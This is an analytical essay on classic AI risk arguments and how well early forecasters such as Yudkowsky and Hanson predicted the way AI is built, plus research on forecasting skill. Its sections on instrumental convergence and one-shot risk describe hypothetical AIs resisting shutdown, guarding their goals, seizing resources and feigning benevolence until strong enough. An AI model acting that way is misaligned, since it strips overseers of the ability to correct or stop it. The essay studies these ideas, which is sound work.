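# Weighing AI risk arguments whose proponents mispredicted how AI would be built

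## What did early AI risk writers argue, and how did they expect AI to be built?

According to the classic argument for AI risk, machines far more intelligent than people would probably pursue goals that clash with human survival, and people might have no way to stop them. A handful of writers developed the argument between about 2000 and 2014, building partly on an older idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a series of improvements that would leave human intelligence far behind.

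Three of the later writers matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, described the "drives" he expected to find in any advanced AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, observed that very little writing on AI accidents of this scale existed beyond Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). A mistake these two shared is therefore a mistake in most of the early literature.

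They also expected people to build such machines in a particular way, but developers have since built AI differently. People disagree about how much this should count against the early writers' conclusions.

### The argument in four steps

1. People can build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. The goals of such a machine need not resemble human goals.
3. Almost any goal gives the machine reasons to protect itself and to gain resources and power.
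4. People may get only one attempt, because a machine with enough power could block every later correction.

If all four hold, then catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, and avoiding it means solving the problem of the machine's goals in advance.

Bostrom argued that such machines are possible because the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist, and the brain has physical limits that computers don't share. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and anyone can copy a program. Bostrom thought superintelligence was "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, but he didn't claim that a breakthrough was close.

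The claim about goals, called the *orthogonality thesis*, is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which more or less every point is a possible mind. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not determine what the ends are. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build. It implies that intelligence alone would not guarantee kindness, but it does not show that an intelligent machine would do any harm.

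The argument that such an AI would cause harm relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist changes to itself. Omohundro (2007) made the case at length in *The Basic AI Drives*. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation, Omohundro (2009) illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win if it is switched off, so it will try to keep people away from the switch. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it will guard that goal. More energy and computing power would help it play better, so it will try to get them, with no built-in concern for whoever has them now. These behaviors follow from having a goal and planning well, even though nobody programmed them.

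Bostrom lists five such convergent aims: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips does not guarantee restraint, since the machine could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32. Omohundro qualifies his drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and Bostrom concedes that an agent surrounded by rivals of similar strength may find that trying to seize resources is not worthwhile.

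A hard engineering problem becomes a possible cause of human extinction if people get only one attempt at it. Bostrom wrote that a hostile superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Testing beforehand might not help much. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) warned in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom also asked why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to take over the world. He identified several restraints that commonly hold back human groups: aversion to risk, uncertainty about the result, fear of betrayal by insiders, moral objections, and the harm to people. A single machine with one overriding goal might have none of these restraints.

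Early AI risk writers differed in how confident they were in the argument. Bostrom warns in the preface to his book that many of its points are probably wrong. Garfinkel (2022) reports in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky has recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time were too incomplete to justify a figure that high.

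### The AI they pictured

The central idea was the *seed AI*, a hand-designed program meant to improve its own code until it was far more intelligent than people. Bostrom described a seed AI that would at first improve through trial and error and with its programmers' help. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to design new algorithms, and each version would design a better one.

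Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a seed AI itself. Garfinkel recounts that in 2001 the institute was promoting Flare, a new programming language for building it, and that Yudkowsky then expected the AI to be finished around 2008 or 2010. In a 2005 recruitment essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the project could manage with very few people, provided they were brilliant, because a deep enough theory of intelligence would save labor.

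The best-known description of how AI would be built comes from a 2011 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it alongside their long exchange of blog posts from 2008. Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement." In his scenario, a programming team much like the hopeful ones of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and works in a basement until it has built an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows.

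Computing power played a small part in how Yudkowsky and colleagues expected AI to be built. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody had that insight. Their reasons came from biology. A person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for building a mind cannot be very long. Chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones but do no science, which suggested to Yudkowsky that a small change in design can make an enormous difference in ability.

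What was supposed to come next is a *fast takeoff*, also called "FOOM": a jump from below-human to far-above-human ability within hours, days or weeks. Bostrom draws the line a little tighter, at minutes, hours or days, and separates this from a moderate takeoff (months or years) and a slow one (decades or centuries). He expresses the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

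Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly as long as people do the designing. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and the effort rises with its intelligence. If the effort equals *c* times the intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance is a constant *R*, then intelligence grows at the rate *cI/R*, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.7 × *R/c*. Growth is faster if *R* falls, and dwindles if *R* rises steeply enough.

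So the formula allows for a takeoff of one day or of thirty years, depending on *c* and *R*. Bostrom, who called the expression "merely qualitative", had no measurements of either. He argued from imagined cases that recalcitrance could be low near the human level, and concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. Yudkowsky went further. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) in not much more than a week, once the AI had developed nanotechnology.

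Speed matters to the argument because it affects how many attempts people get. Bostrom says that in a slow takeoff people can try one approach after another and train new experts as they go, while in a fast one they have only the preparations they made beforehand.

Hanson rejected much of this at the time. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he used the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968, as a test case. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that plan for years, but the team never came close to taking over anything. Hanson attributed this to most tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

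Bostrom's book goes beyond the scenario of an AI built in a basement. He describes five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, the emulation of whole human brains on computers, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. Under artificial intelligence, he discusses brain-inspired designs and simulated evolution as well as seed AI, and he takes no position on whether the first successful design would copy the brain. He also gives a full chapter to worlds in which many powerful AIs exist side by side. Readers who treat Bostrom and Yudkowsky as having made one joint prediction will attribute to Bostrom claims that he only listed as possibilities.

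### How language models are made

*Language models* now dominate the field. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the correct answer more likely. After trillions of words, the network can write prose and computer code, translate between languages and answer questions in most subjects.

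After this stage, a network continues whatever text it receives, which is not yet very useful. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They also give it problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics or programming, and strengthen the patterns that led to success. By 2026, language models also work as agents. The developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This cycle can run for hours on one assignment.

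Early AI risk writers expected a seed AI's abilities to come mostly from its design. The code that trains a language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities come from data and enormous amounts of computing power. Large companies train these models in data centers that cost billions of dollars, and they normally get a more capable system by training a new model rather than by letting the old one rewrite itself.

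Bostrom contrasts the seed AI with Alan Turing's "child machine", which is closer to a language model because it keeps a relatively fixed design and develops by taking in content. But in one of Bostrom's thought experiments, a machine first learns to read as well as a ten-year-old and then reads the Library of Congress in a few weeks, whereas a language model gains whatever understanding it has from the reading itself.

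Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about an AI's motivations, reasoning that code runs almost perfectly predictably on a chip. But a language model's goals, if it has any, are spread across the same billions of numbers as everything else it has learned, and no line of code specifies them. Omohundro allowed that early systems might have goals "buried" in an algorithm in this way, but he expected them to make those goals explicit as they improved themselves.

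### Mechanism claims and outcome claims

This literature mixes two kinds of prediction. A *mechanism claim* is a prediction about how advanced AI would be built, including who would build it, with what methods and with how much computing power. One example is the claim that a small team would write a seed AI in a basement. An *outcome claim* is a prediction about what advanced AI would do or cause, for example that it would seek power or cause human extinction.

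*Separability* is the degree to which an outcome claim keeps its support when the mechanism claim that came with it proves false. If the only reason to expect an AI to seize power was that it would rewrite itself over a weekend, separability is low, because the outcome claim has no other support. Separability is high if the reasons apply just as well to a system that a large company trained over several months. The *discount* is how much confidence in an outcome claim should fall because its proponents got the mechanism wrong. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether the discount is close to nothing or most of the confidence one had.

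Some people reject the predicted catastrophe because AI has not developed the way it was predicted to. On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The full statement appears in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post endorsing it on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Sacks said the narratives assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon reach godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models performed similarly on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing. He concluded that this was not "the stuff of apocalyptic pronouncements", and quoted with approval a forecast that power would be balanced among many AIs and their users,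 with no single AI able to turn everyone into paperclips. He added that the race was moving fast and that the situation could change.

Sacks's evidence all concerns the mechanism. To draw a conclusion about the paperclip scenario, he also needs the premise that catastrophe requires one AI to race far ahead of the rest, and his statement does not argue for it. Garfinkel, who considers the risk from AI extremely serious, gives the premise some support. He calls fast takeoff arguably the central premise of the classic arguments, because the writers who made them so often started from it and built the rest on it. But Omohundro told an audience in Memphis that he did not care whether a goal-seeking system was made from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since all of them were "subject to the same kinds of pressures".

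## How well did their predictions hold up?

Yudkowsky got most of his predictions about how people would build advanced AI wrong. Hanson, who argued with him about it between 2008 and 2013, did somewhat better. Bostrom and Omohundro made few predictions that anyone can check yet, so the early writers' track record depends largely on Yudkowsky's predictions.

The most systematic scoring is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous 1a3orn. It uses only the collected debate, which runs to roughly 700 pages, because a critic who can choose from a lifetime of writing can make almost anyone look brilliant or foolish. It covers only predictions on which the following fifteen years brought strong evidence. For each one, 1a3orn asks whether events would have been more surprising to a reader who believed Hanson or to one who believed Yudkowsky.

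1a3orn found five predictions fairly easy to judge and two harder, and concluded that Hanson did a little better. The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weighs the topics. 1a3orn also admits to skimming parts of the book, so the list may be missing some predictions.

The review dates from 2023, when AI systems could not plan far ahead or act on their own for long. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which changes some of the verdicts.

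### Where Yudkowsky did better

Cyc is a database of facts about the world that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his team began entering by hand in the 1980s. An entry might link "Bob" to "engineer" through "works as", and a reasoning program draws conclusions from millions of such entries. Hanson thought this was a promising route to AI and expected serious projects to import Cyc's contents. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. He argued that replacing every English word in Cyc with a random symbol would reveal that the program contained no knowledge of the real world.

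Yudkowsky was right, since the developers of language models did not need Cyc. Hanson had also predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing first. Zack Davis pointed out Hanson's prediction in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

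Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before *whole-brain emulation*, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Hanson thought emulation slightly more likely to come first. In 2023 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men had given very wide ranges for the dates. The point deserves more weight now, because AI writes much of the world's new software and nobody has emulated a human brain.

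Hanson's method for predicting when AI would arrive has also held up poorly. He asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, answered 5%, which at a steady pace would put human ability another 380 years away. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Jotto999's essay, reported that one of OpenAI's language models had solved nine of the ten letter puzzles he tried from Mitchell's field.

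### Where Hanson did better

Yudkowsky expected one AI to race ahead of the world partly because he thought AIs would struggle to share what they had learned. He argued that if two AIs each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concept of it, whatever they then built on those concepts would in effect be written in two different languages, even if both AIs ran the same code. The barrier would be higher still between AIs of different designs. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then converge, and that sharing would become easier as AI designs converged.

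AI designs did converge. Most leading systems now use the *transformer*, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and engineers routinely adapt networks that others have trained. 1a3orn notes that they can also average the numbers inside two image generators and get a sensible blend. But this usually fails unless both models descend from the same original, so Yudkowsky's apple example is partly right.

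In 2023, people had to move learned content between AIs because no AI was enough of an agent to do it itself. Agents now pass work to one another in plain text, and developers train models on other models' output. Text carries much less information than the direct exchange of concepts that Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing, but it works even between models from rival companies.

Yudkowsky similarly predicted that improvements to the AI programs themselves would not spread between projects. In 2011 he compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members. In 2008 he had made the prediction conditional on the field still consisting of projects with incompatible designs. The field no longer fits that description, since a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. 1a3orn judged Hanson's position "entirely correct".

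Leading companies have since become more secretive about their methods, and they keep some of their strongest models to themselves. But several of them sell models of similar ability, and the best models that anyone can download are only some months behind. Hanson's prediction was still the more accurate one here, but it overlaps heavily with the prediction about sharing learned content, so counting the two separately exaggerates his lead.

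The most important wrong prediction was about computing power. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time, or maybe one from 1996. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it", but it was consistent with everything else he said about hardware. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously."

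That is a good description of what happened a year later. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom in 2012, owed its success mainly to graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network than before. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used in training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Over eight years, that is an increase of about 65,000 times.

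Yudkowsky later said that researchers relied on enormous computing power because they weren't clever enough to manage without it. This may well be true, but nobody can test it yet. Small models that run on a good home computer now outperform the largest models of 2023 at many tasks, which gives the idea some support. But companies train these small models in data centers, often on the output of larger ones.

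Another passage in Hanson and Yudkowsky is arguably worse for Yudkowsky than anything in the 2023 review. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. He allowed that such hopes were not necessarily false, but the only approaches he said would eventually work were copying the brain and simulating evolution. Of the five, the supercomputer plan is the closest to what developers did.

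The idea that a small team would build advanced AI has also held up badly, although it looked more plausible for a while. In a 2022 comment on Jotto999's essay, Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI seemed even less likely than it had in 2008. Another commenter, habryka, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, an early language model, and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but pointed out that such projects now needed huge contracts for computing power. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and habryka accepted this as evidence against the small-team view. Some of the 290 worked on legal or product matters, but frontier AI companies have kept growing since.

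### Two predictions that are hard to call

Hanson thought an AI would have to inherit a large part of what people have learned and written down, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as support, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that this was very weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to manage without that knowledge.

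1a3orn counted GPT-4 as evidence for Hanson, because it was far more general than any game-playing program and its training used a large fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn still declined to name a winner, because it was unclear in 2023 which kind of system would matter more. By late 2026 the evidence favors Hanson, since all the leading general-purpose systems start from human text. Yudkowsky's view still has some support, because models now gain a good deal of their skill from practicing on problems with checkable answers, without needing human solutions to copy.

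Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and Davis counts this against him. But Hanson's reason was that an AI needs plenty of good content as well as a good structure. Language models are trained on internet text, which is both raw data and human content, so they undermine his conclusion but support his reason for it.

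The other disputed prediction is about how many insights human-level AI would require. Yudkowsky thought that about ten more deep insights separated the AI of 2011 from human-level AI, though later in the same debate he said one or two might be enough. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. But the basic design of a language model is simple enough to fit in a short program, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. 1a3orn leans toward Hanson on how much work it takes to build advanced AI and toward Yudkowsky on how simple the design is. Nothing since 2023 has settled which of these questions the two men were arguing about.

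### Did Yudkowsky win the debate?

Yudkowsky has written that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" when one compares their debate with what happened. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each subject, in which case something as general as GPT-3 should not have existed. Yudkowsky recalled having argued that people can design cars even though the brain has no region for designing cars, and that this was a hint that a simple design could handle many subjects.

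1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that argument. The book does contain Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to replace a human in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. He did not expect a world of specialized AIs that could match a human only as a group. He understood Hanson to expect this, but warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view.

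The 2023 review left the claim about breadth undecided because no AI could yet plan over long periods. It can be decided now, since a single model writes software, works on research mathematics and carries out plans that take hours. Christiano had already rated Yudkowsky "unusually good" on this point in 2022. So the transcript supports Yudkowsky on how broad AI's abilities would be, but it does not support the claim that he predicted a simple design would be enough.

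In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also listed in advance some outcomes that would count against him. He thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial understanding would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while the AI itself could do little to improve its own design. He wrote that this would count as a hit against him "to some degree". It is a fair description of language models up to about 2024, so it should count against him.

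He more firmly ruled out another outcome, in which programmers push an AI past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly, with no intelligence explosion. AI now does a growing share of AI research, and this prediction is still open.

Yudkowsky was more careful about speed than his critics suggest. Garfinkel holds the figure of twenty orders of magnitude against him, but that figure came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process. He expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some number of years. The next day he added that a takeoff lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. The gradual progress of the past decade therefore does not refute him by itself.

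### Older and clearer misses

Some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions are easy to score because they had dates attached. Garfinkel collected several in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to wipe out humanity by default. He also hoped his own team would build an AI, and expected it to surpass humans by 2020 at the latest. The documentation for Flare said it would solve problems that no other programming language could realistically handle. None of these predictions came true.

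Garfinkel says that he chose failed predictions, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He later explained that he had found the material a few years earlier, while reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and that it lowered his opinion of Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last revised the essay on nanotechnology, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003.

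Garfinkel still thinks the nanotechnology forecast is informative because it resembles Yudkowsky's current view of AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky predicted near-certain doom from a new technology when most people did not expect it. But a list of selected misses isn't enough to tell how often he was wrong, and people disagree about how much such a record should affect trust in his other forecasts.

### The trouble with scoring vague predictions

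Jotto999 argues that Yudkowsky has no forecasting record at all, good or bad. A real one needs forecasts that the forecaster

- wrote down in advance,
- worded clearly enough for people to agree on whether the event happened,
- expressed as probabilities, and
- made often enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

The essay compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble without giving a date, then takes credit each time the market falls. It acknowledges that he has made two proper bets, one with the economist Bryan Caplan and one with Christiano.

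Hanson had said much the same during the debate. When Yudkowsky mocked a list of failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Hanson commented that to score forecasts you want a probability for each item and someone else's forecasts to compare. The debate has rival forecasts but very few probabilities. A reader can't tell whether Yudkowsky was 60% or 99% sure that learned content would be hard to share, and a miss at 99% should count against him much more than a miss at 60%.

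Asking who would have been more surprised is a way around this, but not a very reliable one. As Davis objected, a surprise isn't much harder to explain away than a weak argument. The objection is strongest for the predictions about human content and insights, which each side can interpret in its own favor. It is weak for Cyc or computing power. Nobody who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have expected companies to spend billions of dollars on data centers to train a single type of neural network.

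### What the early writers got right

Yudkowsky and Bostrom treated general AI as a serious possibility when most people did not. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recalled in the comments on Jotto999's essay that ten years earlier Yudkowsky was at the "important and sooner than you think" end of the range of opinion. Many others thought general AI would never arrive or never matter. People who followed the subject typically thought it might matter but was 50 to 100 years away. Yudkowsky's end of the range has turned out to be much closer to the truth.

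Hanson deserves some of the same credit, because he also expected machine intelligence to transform the world, probably within the century. Correctly predicting that AI would matter also doesn't show that someone was right to call it dangerous.

Yudkowsky did well in predicting AI rather than brain emulations, and general systems rather than specialized ones. His predictions about hardware, team size and the spread of ideas between projects were poor. Those predictions had made it seem plausible that one project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world, so the errors weaken that scenario more than the rest of his case.

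| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI deserves serious attention (Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson) | AI is a central concern of companies and governments | Right | High |
| Cyc is a dead end (Yudkowsky) | Language models made no use of it | Right | High |
| AI will come before brain emulation (Yudkowsky) | AI is in wide use; nobody has emulated a human brain | Right | High |
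| One AI will handle many kinds of work (Yudkowsky) | Single models do so | Right | High |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they learn (Yudkowsky) | Engineers reuse trained networks; agents exchange text | Mostly wrong | Fairly high |
| Improvements will stay within one project (Yudkowsky) | Rival companies have similar models | Wrong | High |
| Design matters far more than computing power (Yudkowsky) | Progress has depended on huge increases in computing power | Wrong so far | High |
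| A small team will build advanced AI (Yudkowsky) | Large companies build it | Wrong so far | Fairly high |
| Human-made content matters little (Yudkowsky) | Leading models start from human text, then also learn by practice | Leans wrong | Medium |
| A few deep insights will be enough (Yudkowsky) | Simple basic design, vast amounts of engineering detail | Unclear | Low |
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction by default (Yudkowsky) | Did not happen | Wrong | Very high |
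| Yudkowsky's team will build superhuman AI by 2020 (Yudkowsky) | Did not happen | Wrong | Very high |
| Flare will solve problems that other languages can't (Yudkowsky's institute) | Did not happen | Wrong | High |
| AI will improve itself far beyond human level within two years or less (Yudkowsky) | Has not happened | Open | Too early to score |

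## Does a missed prediction show that a forecaster's other predictions are unreliable?

A single missed prediction is weak evidence about a forecaster's other predictions. A long record is much better evidence, because people who forecast well one year usually forecast well the next. But researchers have measured this mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year and a half, and nobody has shown that it holds for predictions about AI made several decades ahead.

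### How researchers measure forecasting skill

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 90%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A miss at 60% costs 0.36, while a miss at 99% costs 0.98.

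The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

A single score depends heavily on luck, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one in ten of their 90% forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, therefore define skill as consistently strong performance compared with other people on the same kind of task. To find the best forecasters, they advise starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. By comparison, the 2023 review of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate judged seven predictions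 and compared two forecasters.

### How well skill lasts

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. The team called its top performers *superforecasters*. In the second year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, giving equal odds to every possible answer would have earned a score of 0.53, and the best superforecaster earned 0.14. (These scores use a doubled version of the formula, which runs from 0 to 2.)

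Forecasters who did well one year tended to do well the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, gives the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next as 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back toward the average. Mellers and colleagues reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions over two years. The project had put them together in elite teams, so working with good colleagues may explain some of their continued accuracy.

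In a newer analysis of the same tournament, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with the same person's accuracy in the next. For single forecasts, the correlation was only 0.13. Squaring these figures shows that past accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in a season's average accuracy, but less than 2% of the variation in the accuracy of a single forecast. A prediction of human extinction is a single forecast, so even a proper tournament record would be little help in judging whether it was better than other people's.

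Readers often judge a forecaster by the quality of the reasoning instead, which works to some extent. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check each written explanation for sixty patterns, such as using statistics about similar past events or oversimplifying a complex situation. The combined rating correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy. Human raters did somewhat worse, partly because their ratings rose strongly with word count, which had almost no relationship to a forecast's accuracy.

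All these results come from short-range forecasting. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports horizons of a few weeks to several months, and *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the longest forecast looked 549 days ahead. The questions covered many topics, mostly in politics, economics and security.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over poorly to AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to predict AI scores on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress, and that superforecasters missed by the widest margins. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

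### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a study meant to connect short-range accuracy with beliefs about the distant future. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. They answered 172 questions, some due to resolve within two years and others as late as 2100. They also discussed their reasons in writing, and the institute paid them for persuasiveness as well as accuracy.

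*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) first reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

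By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI progress, and on all four the outcome surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
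| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better on these four questions, but the questions aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Multiplying the ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence for them.

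The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted about twice as much carbon dioxide capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' figures were far too high. So the experts may have known more about AI, or they may have expected technology in general to move faster. Four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

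Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups also did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those questions.

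The institute then checked whether participants who had forecast the previous three years more accurately gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result undermines a popular argument on each side. The tournament shows neither that better forecasters are less worried about AI nor that the experts, who made better guesses about AI tests, are right about extinction. In 2023, participants who were best at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of risk, a hint in the skeptics' favor, but accuracy about real events has not shown the same pattern. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have conscious experiences, likewise found that skill at predicting others' answers was mostly unrelated to the experts' own views. Only four of about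 50 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

The result does not show that short-run accuracy is useless for judging long-run forecasts. Researchers can't test that until they know how the long-run forecasts turned out, which will take decades. The tournament compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs, so even a strong correlation would have left open whether the accurate forecasters were right about 2100.

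A real link could also have gone undetected. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend 100. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and measurement noise makes real correlations look weaker. The risk estimates are noisy too. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested it on them.

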